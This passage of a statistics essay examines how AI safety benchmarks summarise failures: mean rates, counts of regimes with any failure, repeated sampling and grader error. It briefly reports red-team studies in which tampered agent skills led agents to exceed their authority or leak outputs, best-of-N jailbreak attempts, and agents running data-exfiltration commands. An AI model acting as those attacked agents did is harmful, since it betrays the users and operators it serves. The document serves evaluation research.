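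Chen and colleagues show that the seemingly simpler method of putting the observed rate into $1-(1-p)^m$ gives an estimate that is biased downward. The curve flattens as $p$ rises, so overestimating the rate raises the result by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it. For invented model B, with 10 runs per regime, this method gives an expected count of 3.1, compared with 3.7 from the unbiased formula.

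The correction can reduce a large test to a smaller size but cannot enlarge a small one, because the extra runs might produce failures in regimes that have none so far. If evaluators ran each prompt several times, they should draw prompts at random and keep all the runs of each one. Drawing single runs instead would cover more prompts than a real test of that size would.

It also assumes that evaluators did not choose the extra runs because they were likely to fail. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the results of the 5-run evaluation to predict which prompts without failures were most likely to fail later. The top-ranked 10% of these prompts included 25.4% of those that later failed for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma. Such a search is a good way to find failures with a limited budget, but its count is not comparable with one from an ordinary test, even after correction.

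### Any run, any prompt, any regime

"Any failure" can mean at least one failure across repeated runs of a prompt, across the prompts in a regime, or across the regimes in a benchmark, and these can give very different rates. Suppose a benchmark has 8 regimes, 25 prompts per regime and 10 runs per prompt, and every run has an independent 1% chance of failing. A given prompt then has a 9.6% chance of failing at least once, a given regime has a 92% chance, and the system is practically certain to fail somewhere. Someone could report that the system failed in 9.6% of cases or in 92% of cases, depending on whether a "case" is a prompt or a regime.

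Evaluators checking whether a regime contains any failures learn more from running new prompts than from repeating old ones. For Qwen, 771 of 5,694 prompts failed at least once in five runs, so five runs of one randomly chosen prompt had a 13.5% chance of including a failure. One run each of five randomly chosen prompts would have had about a 32% chance, even though the average failure rate is the same.

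*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes a similar confusion in programming evaluations. The pass@k formula assumes that the $n$ samples are independent attempts by a model at the same problem. Some evaluations instead set $n$ to the number of test cases that a single program has to pass. *Beyond Pass@k* calls this a category error because it treats varied test cases as independent attempts.

Evaluators can also require failure in every run instead of at least one. A prompt that fails half the time has a 99.9% chance of failing at least once in 10 independent runs, and a 0.1% chance of failing in all 10. The same choice applies to repeated grading. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that measured attack success fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when all ten verdicts had to agree. Evaluators can count a single failure when they want to find out which failures are possible, and require failure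 in every run when they want failures they can reproduce on demand.

### How the count grows with repeated attempts

The number of prompts with at least one success, or at least one failure, grows with repeated attempts, but usually much more slowly than it would if every prompt had the same probability. Chen and colleagues' programming model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. If every problem had had the same 28.8% chance of success, 100 attempts would have solved all of them. The actual chances varied widely, and were 90%, 17% and 0.5% for three example problems.

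Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this variation into a forecast of how attacks succeed. An attacker makes $N$ attempts at each harmful request and succeeds if any attempt works. They assume that the success probabilities of the requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$, the share of requests on which every attempt has failed is then approximately

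$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole.

If every request had the same success probability, the share of requests for which no attempt has succeeded would shrink exponentially as attempts increase. Under the beta distribution, it shrinks much more slowly, at a speed set by $\alpha$, which is small when many requests have success probabilities close to zero. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, a value Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, ten times as many attempts reduce the share by about 60%. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler baseline.

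Success rates can rise at different speeds as attempts are added, which can reverse a ranking. Feng and colleagues tested two attack methods against GPT-4.1 mini and found that one had the lower success rate on a single attempt but the higher rate by 15 attempts. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example of such a reversal with two sets of three problems. The chances of solving the problems are 0.1%, 70% and 90% in one set, and 5%, 10% and 25% in the other.

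If these were the failure probabilities of two systems in three regimes, their mean failure rates would be 53% and 13%. With one run per regime, the expected number of regimes with any failure would be 1.6 for the first system and 0.4 for the second. With 20 runs per regime, it would be 2.0 and 2.5, because the first system almost never fails in one of its regimes. The ranking by count therefore depends on the number of runs, and at 20 runs it is the reverse of the ranking by mean.

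The count also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's outputs are. A higher temperature makes unlikely outputs more common. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best results with one attempt per problem, and 0.8 with 100 attempts, probably because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. They are probably also more likely to include a failure, so a higher temperature could raise the any-failure count without raising the mean failure rate. Evaluators who compare counts should therefore keep both the temperature and the number of runs fixed.

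### Whether a failure probability is ever exactly zero

The any-failure count can be lower than the number of regimes in which the system can fail, because testing can miss failures. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the ponds that contain a species of toad, because observers can visit a pond and miss the toads. The bird-survey paper *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* uses the term "naive occupancy" for the number of sites with at least one detection.

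MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, developed a correction based on repeated visits. Let $\psi$ be the probability that a species is present at a site and $p$ the probability of detecting it on one visit if it is there. A site with no detections in $T$ visits either has the species, which observers missed every time, or does not have it. The probability of this result is

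$$\psi(1-p)^T+(1-\psi).$$

The pattern of detections at the other sites provides information about $p$, which makes it possible to estimate $\psi$. In a survey of wetlands in Maryland, volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites (34%). The model's estimate of the share of sites with toads was 49%, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Volunteers heard spring peepers, a kind of frog, at 83% of sites, and the model's estimate was only slightly higher, at 85%.

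In AI testing, a site corresponds to a regime, a visit to a run, and an occupied site to a regime in which failure is possible. The model assumes that observers never report a species that is absent, so the grader must produce no false alarms. Detections must also be fairly common. In simulations with 20 to 60 sites, MacKenzie and colleagues found that the estimates were reasonably unbiased with at least five visits and a detection probability of 30% or more. At low detection probabilities, the estimates were often wrong and sometimes approached 100%. A benchmark with eight regimes and failure probabilities near 1% is well outside the conditions in which the model worked.

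*Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous* defends the correction but acknowledges that it makes estimates less precise. With few sites, the corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the naive one, but the data do not show whether this is the case or whether the naive estimate has a large bias. Surveying more sites improves the corrected estimate but does not remove the naive one's bias.

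The Broadwater experiment lets us try the correction on language models, with the 5-run evaluation as the survey and the 150-run evaluation as a check. The table compares two predictions from the 5-run data. The first uses the simplest occupancy model, in which some prompts never fail and all the others share one failure probability. The second uses the beta distribution, in which every prompt has its own failure probability above zero, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set to match the 5-run failure rate and count.

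| Model | Prompts with any failure in 5 runs | Occupancy model's prediction for 150 runs | Beta distribution's prediction for 150 runs | Observed in 150 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 771 | about 790 | about 1,460 | 1,554 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 84 | about 90 | about 210 | 290 |

The occupancy model accounts for almost none of the failing prompts that five runs missed. It estimates that the prompts that can fail for Qwen fail in about 54% of runs, so five runs should have caught nearly all of them. But the prompts with failures in the longer evaluation failed in about 28% of runs on average, and many failed much less often. The paper on bird surveys describes the same error, in which models tend to overestimate detection and undercount occupied sites when some sites are harder to survey than others.

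The beta distribution comes much closer, which suggests that many prompts without observed failures have a small probability of failure rather than zero. Some could still be exactly zero, because a model with one group of prompts that never fail and another with widely varying probabilities might fit just as well, and no finite test can distinguish a probability of zero from one in a billion.

Failure rates of exactly zero are also probably uncommon. Language models sample each word or word fragment from a probability distribution, and ordinary sampling leaves some probability, however small, for almost any continuation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* reports that many prompts had small but nonzero probabilities of producing an undesired behavior, including prompts that the models usually refused. Exact zeros are more plausible when something outside the model makes a failure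 impossible, such as lack of access to a tool the failure requires.

If nearly every regime has some chance of failure, nearly every system can fail in all or almost all of the 8 regimes. The any-failure count distinguishes invented models A, B and C only because the test was small enough for some regimes to have no observed failures.

### Counting regimes above a stated rate

A more useful target is the number of regimes in which the failure probability exceeds a stated threshold $\tau$:

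$$\#\{\,r : p_r > \tau\,\}.$$

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses a similar quantity, the share of prompts whose probability of producing a behavior is above a threshold. This share can differ between two systems that both have a small chance of failing everywhere, while the number of regimes where failure is possible would be the same for both.

The simplest estimate is the number of regimes with a realized failure rate above the threshold. Suppose again that a system has a failure probability of 1% in all eight regimes, and set the threshold at 5%, so the correct count is zero. With 10 runs per regime, the expected number of regimes above the threshold is 0.8, because a single failure already gives a realized rate of 10%. The expected number falls to 0.2 with 25 runs and to less than 0.01 with 100. More testing therefore moves this count toward the correct answer, while the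 any-failure count for the same system rises toward 8.

With a threshold of 5%, the counts for the invented models are 1 for A, 2 for B, and 0 for C and D. Only A has a regime above 10%. In a test with 25 runs per regime, any threshold below 4% gives the same result as the any-failure count, because one failure in 25 runs is 4%.

When several regimes have failure rates near the threshold, a small change in the threshold can change the count a lot. Evaluators can base the threshold on expected use. If a regime will receive 10,000 requests a year and the developer can accept one failure a year, the threshold is 0.01%. Setting the threshold this way before the test also gives evaluators less room to pick one that favors a particular model.

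For the most severe harms, the acceptable rate may be so low that the two counts agree in practice. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a regime exactly at that rate has only about a 0.025% chance of producing a failure in 25 independent runs. One valid failure is therefore strong evidence that the regime is above the threshold. If there are no failures, the regime could still be on either side, because 25 passes are almost equally likely just above and just below a threshold that low.

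## How the two numbers constrain each other

The mean failure rate limits the values that the any-failure count can take. Suppose a model has $K$ failures in total, with $n$ runs in each of $R$ regimes. One regime can contain at most $n$ failures, so $K$ failures need at least $K/n$ regimes, rounded up. Each regime in the count needs a failure of its own, so the count cannot exceed $K$, and it cannot exceed $R$ either:

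$$\left\lceil \frac{K}{n} \right\rceil \;\le\; \text{any-failure count} \;\le\; \min(R, K).$$

$K/n$ equals $R$ times the mean failure rate, so a reader can calculate the lower limit from the mean alone. The limit also holds when regimes have different numbers of runs, because no regime's failure rate can exceed 100%.

Invented models A and B each have 10 failures and 25 runs per regime, so the number of regimes with any failure could be anything from 1 to 8. It is 1 for A and 8 for B. Invented model C has three failures, so its count could only be 1, 2 or 3, and it is 3.

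Together, the two numbers also give the average failure rate in the regimes where the model failed:

$$\frac{R \times \text{mean failure rate}}{\text{any-failure count}}.$$

Among regimes with any failure, the average failure rate is 40% for A, 5% for B and 4% for C. At a given mean, a lower count always means a higher average failure rate in those regimes. A's worst regime has five times the failure rate of B's, yet a reader who tries to minimize both numbers would prefer A, because the means are equal and A has the lower count.

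### The count expected if failures fell at random

To judge whether a count is low, we can compare it with the count expected if regimes made no difference. Keep the number of failures at 10 and assume that every set of 10 prompts among the 200 is equally likely to be the set that fails. A regime then has no failures if all 10 fall among the other 175 prompts. The expected count is

$$8\left[1-\frac{\binom{175}{10}}{\binom{200}{10}}\right]\approx 6.0.$$

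This is the rarefaction formula, applied here to count the regimes that 10 randomly picked prompts come from. The medical study *A majority of HIV persistence during antiretroviral therapy* uses the same formula to estimate how many distinct viral sequences a smaller sample would contain.

Probability theorists study a simpler version, the occupancy problem, in which balls fall at random into boxes that can hold any number of them. *On moderate deviations in Poisson approximation* (2019) shows that with $K$ balls and $R$ boxes, the expected number of empty boxes is $R(1-1/R)^K$. For 10 balls and 8 boxes, the expected number of occupied boxes is therefore about 5.9. The expected number of regimes with a failure is slightly higher because each prompt can fail only once, so a regime that already has failures has fewer prompts left that could fail.

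The same counting method gives the chance of every possible count.

| Any-failure count with 10 failures placed at random | Chance |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0.2% |
| 4 | 4.4% |
| 5 | 24.7% |
| 6 | 43.5% |
| 7 | 24.0% |
| 8 | 3.2% |

Even if all eight regimes are equally risky, a test with 10 failures will usually have one to three regimes with no failures. Finding two such regimes is therefore little reason to think that they are safer than the rest.

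B's count of 8 is also unusual, since random placement spreads 10 failures over all eight regimes only 3.2% of the time. A very even spread may result from using the same prompts in every regime, such as 25 questions translated into eight languages. If one question fails in every language and nothing else fails, the model has eight failures and a count of 8 of 8, which random placement would produce about 0.3% of the time. Neither summary number shows that all eight failures come from the same question.

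### An exact test for concentration

Evaluators can turn the random-placement comparison into a permutation test by calculating the chance of a count as low as the one they observed. They keep the 200 results fixed, reassign them to regimes in every possible way with 25 in each, and find the share of assignments with a count that low. Here they can find that share by counting the assignments, without simulation.

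For invented model A, the observed count is 1, the lowest possible. There are about $2.2\times10^{16}$ ways to choose which 10 of the 200 prompts fail. In 3,268,760 of them, all 10 are in regime 1, and the same number applies to each of the other regimes. The chance of a count of 1 is therefore

$$\frac{8\binom{25}{10}}{\binom{200}{10}}\approx 1.2\times10^{-9},$$

or about one in 860 million. Chance placement is not a credible explanation for A's results. A much less extreme count would also have been evidence of concentration: with 10 failures, a count of 4 or fewer has a 4.6% chance, just under the conventional 5% limit.

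A low chance shows that failure rates differ between regimes. It doesn't show that the regimes' conditions cause the difference, because regime 1 may contain harder prompts. The calculation assumes one run per prompt and different prompts in each regime. If prompts are run repeatedly, evaluators should keep each prompt's runs together, as with rarefaction, or one bad prompt could look like a bad regime.

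The test has little power when there are only a few failures. C's three failures fell in three different regimes. Random placement would produce this result 67% of the time, and would put the failures in two regimes 32% of the time and in one regime 1.4% of the time. Three failures can therefore give a result below 5% only if they all fall in the same regime. Two failures can never do so, because they would share a regime 12% of the time by chance.

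Under these conditions, a test can easily miss real differences between regimes. Suppose a system fails seven times as often in regime 1 as in each of the others, so that about half of all failures occur there. A test with three failures would detect this only about one time in eight, and a test with 10 failures a little over 40% of the time. C's spread is therefore compatible both with equal risk in every regime and with much higher risk in one.

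Very high failure rates make the count uninformative too. If 60 failures are spread at random over 200 runs, all 8 regimes will have at least one failure more than 99% of the time. A model that failed all 25 runs in two regimes, five runs in a third and one run in each of the other five would also have 60 failures and a count of 8. Evaluators would need the separate regime rates to distinguish this model from one whose failures were spread at random.

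### A model in which failure probability varies between regimes

The permutation test checks whether regimes differ in failure rate. To estimate the expected number of regimes with any failure when their rates differ by a given amount, evaluators can use the beta-binomial model. It draws a failure probability for each regime from a beta distribution and then treats the runs in that regime as independent, each failing with that probability. The previous comparison of 5 and 150 runs per prompt used the same distribution for prompts.

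Two numbers describe the model: the mean failure probability $p$ and the correlation $\rho$ between two runs in the same regime. If one run in a regime fails, the chance that another run there also fails is $p+\rho(1-p)$. With a mean of 5% and a correlation of 0.5, this chance is 52.5%. With a correlation of zero, it would be 5%, the same as for any other run.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, give the formulas for repeated answers to the same problem. The correlation is $\rho = 1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$, so a mean of 5% and a correlation of 0.5 correspond to $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.95$. The chance of no failures in $n$ runs is

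$$\frac{B(\alpha,\,\beta+n)}{B(\alpha,\,\beta)}=\prod_{j=0}^{n-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. For 25 runs this is about 82.5%, so each regime has a 17.5% chance of at least one failure. Over eight regimes, the expected count is 1.4.

| Correlation between runs in the same regime | Expected any-failure count, with a mean of 5% and 25 runs per regime |
|---|---|
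| 0 | 5.8 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 |

The first value is 5.8 instead of 6.0 because the total number of failures can now vary around 10. At a correlation of 1, every regime either always fails or never does, and the expected count is 8 times 5%, or 0.4, which is the lower limit on the count before rounding. A correlation of only 0.1 lowers the expected count by about two regimes.

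With a correlation of 0.5, about 79% of regimes would have a failure probability below 1% and about 4% would have one above 50%. Few regimes would be near the mean of 5%.

Bay and Yearick prove that variation of this kind lowers the chance of at least one event below $1-(1-p)^n$, whatever the shape of the distribution. This is consistent with the earlier result that uneven prompts raise a regime's chance of failing, because that result concerns variation among the prompts inside one regime, where a single very bad prompt ensures a failure. Here the variation is between regimes, so the bad regimes have many failures but each is counted only once, while the good regimes have none.

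Bay and Yearick found correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 between attempts at the same problem for two Llama 3 models answering mathematics problems. The attempts were independent, so the correlation came from differences in difficulty between problems. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) fitted beta distributions to 16 language models' results on 99 coding problems and found that most of the probability lay near 0 or 1, with little near the mean.

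These figures are for individual problems. Correlations within regimes are probably lower, since a regime's failure rate averages over many prompts. It is also hard to estimate a correlation from only a few regimes.

### Failures that occur together

The software faults in the flow simulations of *WingBench* have no bearing on AI safety, but their arithmetic shows how much dependence can reduce the number of groups with any failure. Of the 3,845 audited evaluations, 742 failed at the lowest of the three speeds (19.3%), 765 at the middle speed (19.9%) and 896 at the highest (23.3%). If the failures had been independent, the share of evaluations with at least one would have been

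$$1-(0.807\times0.801\times0.767)\approx 50.4\%.$$

At least one failure occurred in 31.9% of evaluations, or 1,226. Based only on the failure rates at the three speeds, this share could be anywhere from 23.3%, if every evaluation that failed at another speed also failed at the highest speed, to 62.5%, if no evaluation failed twice. The observed share is much nearer the lower end. Evaluations with any failure had 1.96 failures on average, compared with about 1.24 if failures at different speeds were independent.

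The same beta-binomial calculation applies here, but each group is one evaluation with three attempts instead of a regime with 25 runs. It reproduces the 31.9% with a correlation of about 0.58. The 3,845 evaluations were not all separate tests, because the audit included repeated requests and reused results.

### Different models with the same two numbers

The mean and the count together sometimes determine the worst-regime rate. If only one regime has failures, it must contain all of them, as in invented model A. If every failure is in a different regime, as in invented model C, no regime has more than one. Between these extremes, the two numbers only bound the worst-regime rate. If $K$ failures are spread across $c$ regimes of $n$ runs each, it is at least $K/(cn)$ and at most $(K-c+1)/n$, or 100% if that is lower.

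Two more invented models show how wide this range can be.

| Invented model | Failures in regimes 1 to 8 | Mean failure rate | Any-failure count | Worst-regime rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 7, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5% | 4 of 8 | 28% |
| F | 3, 3, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5% | 4 of 8 | 12% |

Blocking regime 1 would remove seven of E's 10 failures but only three of F's. Across the remaining seven regimes, E's mean failure rate would be 1.7% and F's would be 4%. The permutation test doesn't distinguish the models either. It gives 4.6% for both because it uses only the number of failures and the number of regimes with any failure.

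Adding the worst-regime rate would distinguish E from F, but readers still could not tell which regime is the worst. A model with seven failures in regime 8 and one each in regimes 5, 6 and 7 would match E on all three numbers without failing in any regime where E failed.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report a real pair of this kind in *SkillSafetyBench*. They gave AI agents ordinary tasks but tampered with the agents' "skills" (reusable packages of instructions and code) and with supporting files. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out the unsafe action the attack was meant to cause. Two agent programs, Claude Code running the model GLM-5.1 and Codex running MiniMax-M2.7, each failed in 52 of the 155 cases, which covered six risk domains.

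| Risk domain | Claude Code with GLM-5.1 | Codex with MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting misleading context | 9 of 25 (36.0%) | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |
| Exceeding its authority | 11 of 25 (44.0%) | 8 of 25 (32.0%) |
| Running compromised tools | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Corrupted or leaking outputs | 12 of 27 (44.4%) | 6 of 27 (22.2%) |
| Leaving unsafe changes behind | 10 of 26 (38.5%) | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
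| Poisoned knowledge or software | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 4 of 26 (15.4%) |

If each domain is a regime, the two systems have mean failure rates of 33.6% and 33.8%, and both fail in all 6 regimes. Dividing the benchmark into its 30 narrower categories still does not distinguish them by count, because each failed in 25. Placing 52 failures at random would produce failures in about 26 categories, so a count of 25 does not suggest that the failures are concentrated.

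The two systems differ more clearly in their domain rates. A chi-squared test compares the failures in each domain with the number expected if all domains had the same failure probability. Differences as large as those for Codex with MiniMax-M2.7 would arise by chance about 0.1% of the time, compared with about 17% for Claude Code with GLM-5.1. The estimated correlations within domains are about 0.12 for Codex and 0.02 for Claude Code, both well below the figures for individual mathematics problems. These estimates are rough because there are only six domains.

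Comparisons between the two systems in a single domain are less certain. Each system ran each case only once, and results can vary between runs. When Jin and colleagues ran another system three times on 60 of the cases, it failed in 25, 25 and 29 of them. The gap of six failures in the output domain could therefore be partly chance. Still, a company worried about leaks through an agent's output would want to know that one system failed twice as often there, which the mean and the count don't show.

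## How grading errors change each number

The calculations so far assume that every result was graded correctly. In most benchmarks the grader is a program, often a language model following written instructions, and it sometimes marks a pass as a failure (a false positive) or a failure as a pass (a missed failure). A low rate of false positives barely changes the mean failure rate, but the any-failure count can then include many regimes in which nothing failed.

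A grader's sensitivity, $s$, is the share of true failures it marks as failures, and its false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of passes it marks as failures. A true failure is one that meets the benchmark's own criterion for failure, correctly applied. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, also separate the criterion from the grader in this way, and argue that claims about a system's safety are about the criterion.

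### False positives

If a system truly fails with probability $p$, the expected observed failure rate is

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

False positives therefore add at most $f$ to the mean, whatever the number of runs, but their effect on the count grows with the number of runs. If grading errors are independent, the chance that the grader flags at least one run in a regime with no true failures is $1-(1-f)^n$, the formula for seeing at least one failure with $f$ in place of $p$. With a false-positive rate of 1% and 25 prompts per regime, the grader flags 22% of clean regimes, and a system with no failures in eight regimes of this size has a count above zero 87% of the time. With 100 prompts per regime, the grader flags 63% of clean regimes.

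The table shows how a grader with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would score the four invented models if the failures listed earlier are the true ones.

| Invented model | True mean | Expected graded mean | True count | Expected graded count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5.0% | 1 | 2.6 |
| B | 5% | 5.0% | 8 | 7.0 |
| C | 1.5% | 2.2% | 3 | 3.6 |
| D | 0% | 1.0% | 0 | 1.8 |

For A and B, missed failures and false positives almost cancel in the mean rate, but not in the number of regimes with any failure, where A gains more than one regime and B loses one. The grader would give D three or more flags about 32% of the time, so C's three failures are weak evidence that C is worse than D if nobody has checked them.

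The rarer true failures are, the larger the share of flags that are false. With this grader and a true failure rate of 1%, only about 45% of flags would be correct. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect invented citations, reports that when 2% of citations are invented, only about 16% of the flags from the best independent checker are correct. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), an account of 21 automated evaluators in daily use at the education company MagicSchool, reports that once real failures had become rare, even a 1% false-positive rate produced enough false flags to outnumber the real failures and overwhelm the human reviewers.

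### Missed failures

Low sensitivity has the opposite effect, and it hides rare failures more than common ones. A grader with 17% sensitivity would flag at least one of the 10 failures in A's regime 1 about 85% of the time. C has a single failure in each of three regimes, and the grader would have only a 17% chance of catching each one.

Some real graders are this insensitive. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four graders with the majority verdict of human labelers on 596 responses. One grader was a classifier trained for the task, and the others were small general-purpose language models. The false-positive rates in the table follow from the published precision, recall and accuracy. The last two columns apply each grader's error rates to regimes of 25 prompts.

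| Grader | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Expected mean if the true rate is 5% | Chance of flagging a clean regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 20% | 99% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 15% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 14% |

The same system could have an expected mean failure rate from 0.9% to 20%, depending on the grader. The human labelers judged 45% of these responses harmful, so the set probably contained many borderline cases. On a benchmark where most responses are plain refusals, the false-positive rates would probably be lower.

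### Correcting the mean

Evaluators who know a grader's error rates can solve the equation for the true failure rate:

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. For invented model A, the unrounded graded mean is 4.95%. Subtracting 1% and dividing by 0.79 gives the true mean of 5%.

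Evaluators have to estimate $s$ and $f$ from a sample of responses labeled by people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for random error in both this sample and the test. In one of its examples, the grader is right on 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Even with a test of unlimited size, evaluators would need about 200 human labels for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

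The corrected rate is negative whenever the observed rate is below $f$. This can happen by chance, because a grader with a 1% false-positive rate averages two false flags per 200 clean runs but sometimes produces fewer. For invented model D, it would produce none or one about 40% of the time, and if it produced none, the corrected rate would be −1.3%. A negative result can also mean that the estimate of $f$ is too high for the responses in the test.

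*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a classifier to find similar comments in scientific reviews, replaces negative corrected rates with zero. This avoids impossible values but biases the rate upward. D's corrected rate would average about 0.3% over many tests, although D never failed. The study's false-positive rate of 3.2% comes from only three errors in 94 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 9.0%. For a system that fails a few percent of the time, that uncertainty could be larger than the failure rate.

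Dividing by $s-f$ also magnifies chance errors in the observed rate, by a factor of about 1.3 for the grader in the invented example and six for Qwen2.5-7B. If $s$ equals $f$, the grader's verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

More seriously, $s$ and $f$ can differ between the systems being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured $s-f$ for a model grading answers to biology questions and found 0.38 for one system's answers and 0.09 for another's. In biology, a correction that used the same error rates for both systems could therefore give high confidence that the less accurate system was the more accurate one.

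A grader's error rate also depends on which responses it is tested on. The HarmBench classifier correctly graded 90% of the 596 responses above. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used a balanced set where guessing would score 50%, the same classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% for some combinations of model and attack. That study included only responses that another automated grader had already flagged, so it left out the easy refusals. Its results show how graders perform on disputed cases, which decide whether a regime with one flag belongs in the count.

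### Why the correction cannot repair the count

The formula estimates how many flags are false on average, but not which ones. Suppose an evaluator corrects each regime's rate separately and counts the regimes whose corrected rate is above zero. With 25 runs per regime and a false-positive rate of 1%, a regime with one flag has an observed rate of 4% and a corrected rate of about 3.8%. A regime with no flags has a corrected rate of about −1.3%. Every regime with at least one flag is therefore still counted, and the correction doesn't change the total.

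With a false-positive rate above 4%, every regime with a single flag would drop out of the count, including those where the flag was correct. Subtracting the expected number of falsely flagged regimes doesn't work either, because that number depends on how many regimes are clean, which the evaluator is trying to find out.

### What a 200-response check implies for 150 runs

Broadwater and Broadwater checked their automated grader against a human grader on 200 responses, 100 from each model. The automated grader's flags were correct 81.1% of the time (its precision), and it caught 76.0% of the failures that the human grader found (its recall, or sensitivity). The two graders agreed on 80% of the responses. These percentages imply 73 correct flags, 17 false ones and 23 missed failures. The human grader found no failure in 104 responses, so the false-positive rate in the sample was 17 out of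 104, or 16.3%.

This rate cannot apply to the whole experiment. In 150 runs it would produce at least one false flag on almost every prompt, yet 73% of Qwen's prompts had no flags. Using it in the correction formula would also turn Qwen's failure rate of 7.54% into about −15%. The sample had a much higher proportion of failures than the full experiment. The grader flagged 45% of responses in the sample, but only 7.5% of Qwen's and 0.6% of Gemma's overall.

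A much lower false-positive rate could still distort the count at 150 runs. Of the 4,923 Qwen prompts with no flags in the 5-run evaluation, 790 had at least one in the 150-run evaluation. If none of the 4,923 could produce a real failure, a false-positive rate of 0.1%, spread evenly across responses, would still flag about 690 of them. A check with 104 acceptable responses is far too small to rule out such a rate.

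Evenly spread grading errors cannot explain all the flags, because the program that ranked prompts by risk did much better than chance. But false flags may cluster on borderline topics, which the program could learn to recognize. It is still unknown how many of the 1,554 flagged Qwen prompts truly failed.

All 17 false flags in the check had the label "non-refusal", which the grader uses when a model doesn't adequately decline a harmful task. The human grader confirmed the "harmful" label on all 12 responses that had it.

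### Different graders, different counts

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times without changing the wording. They counted a request as successful if any of its 100 answers was graded a success. The success rate was 100% with a check that looked only for refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier, and 50% with a language model given detailed criteria. An informal manual review gave about 42%.

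Part of the gap comes from different definitions, since an answer can avoid refusing without being useful. Some answers that passed the phrase check were incoherent text containing words from the request. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that repeated attempts amplify false positives.

Rewording the grader's instructions can also change the results. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a grading prompt with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to grade the same responses from six models to 400 test requests. DeepSeek V3's failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. MiniMax M2's was 0.0% with one version and between 0.3% and 4.2% with the other eleven, so whether it had any recorded failures depended on the wording. Zhang had no human labels, so the study cannot show which version was most accurate.

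A record of what a system did can settle some of these disputes. Saban tested AI agents in an isolated environment, using three types of attack meant to make the agents send data out. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, while the environment recorded whether the agent had run the network command. If each type of attack is a regime, the two methods give the following results.

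| Model | Judged failure rates | Executed failure rates | Mean: judged, executed | Count: judged, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 30%, 13% | 33%, 14% | 1, 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73%, 77%, 66% | 0%, 92%, 70% | 72%, 54% | 3, 2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96%, 96%, 81% | 0%, 98%, 58% | 91%, 52% | 3, 2 |

For Sonnet 4.6, the judge reported failures only in the regime where none occurred and missed the failures in the other two. Saban read the transcripts and found that in the false positives, the agents had described the harmful script or written it as a dry run without executing it, and the judge mistook this for execution. Execution records are more reliable, but they exist only for harms that leave a trace in the environment, which harmful advice in a text answer does not.

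### Checking the failures that decide the count

Evaluators can reduce these errors by having people check every failure that is the only one recorded in its regime. In the invented example, that is three responses for model C and six for model B. This takes little work because a grader with a 1% false-positive rate produces only about two false flags in 200 clean runs. Evaluators should apply the same checks to every model they compare, since removing false flags from only one model's results would favor it.

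A regime with several flags is less likely to be clean than a regime with one. With 25 runs and a 1% false-positive rate, the grader flags a clean regime at least twice only 2.6% of the time if its errors are independent. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people checked 400 flagged responses. False positives often affected results based on many attempts less than single-attempt results, because most successful cases had several harmful responses. But errors are not always independent, because a grader can wrongly flag the same harmless phrase repeatedly. Reviewers can check a regime's flags until they confirm one, which is enough to keep the regime in the count.

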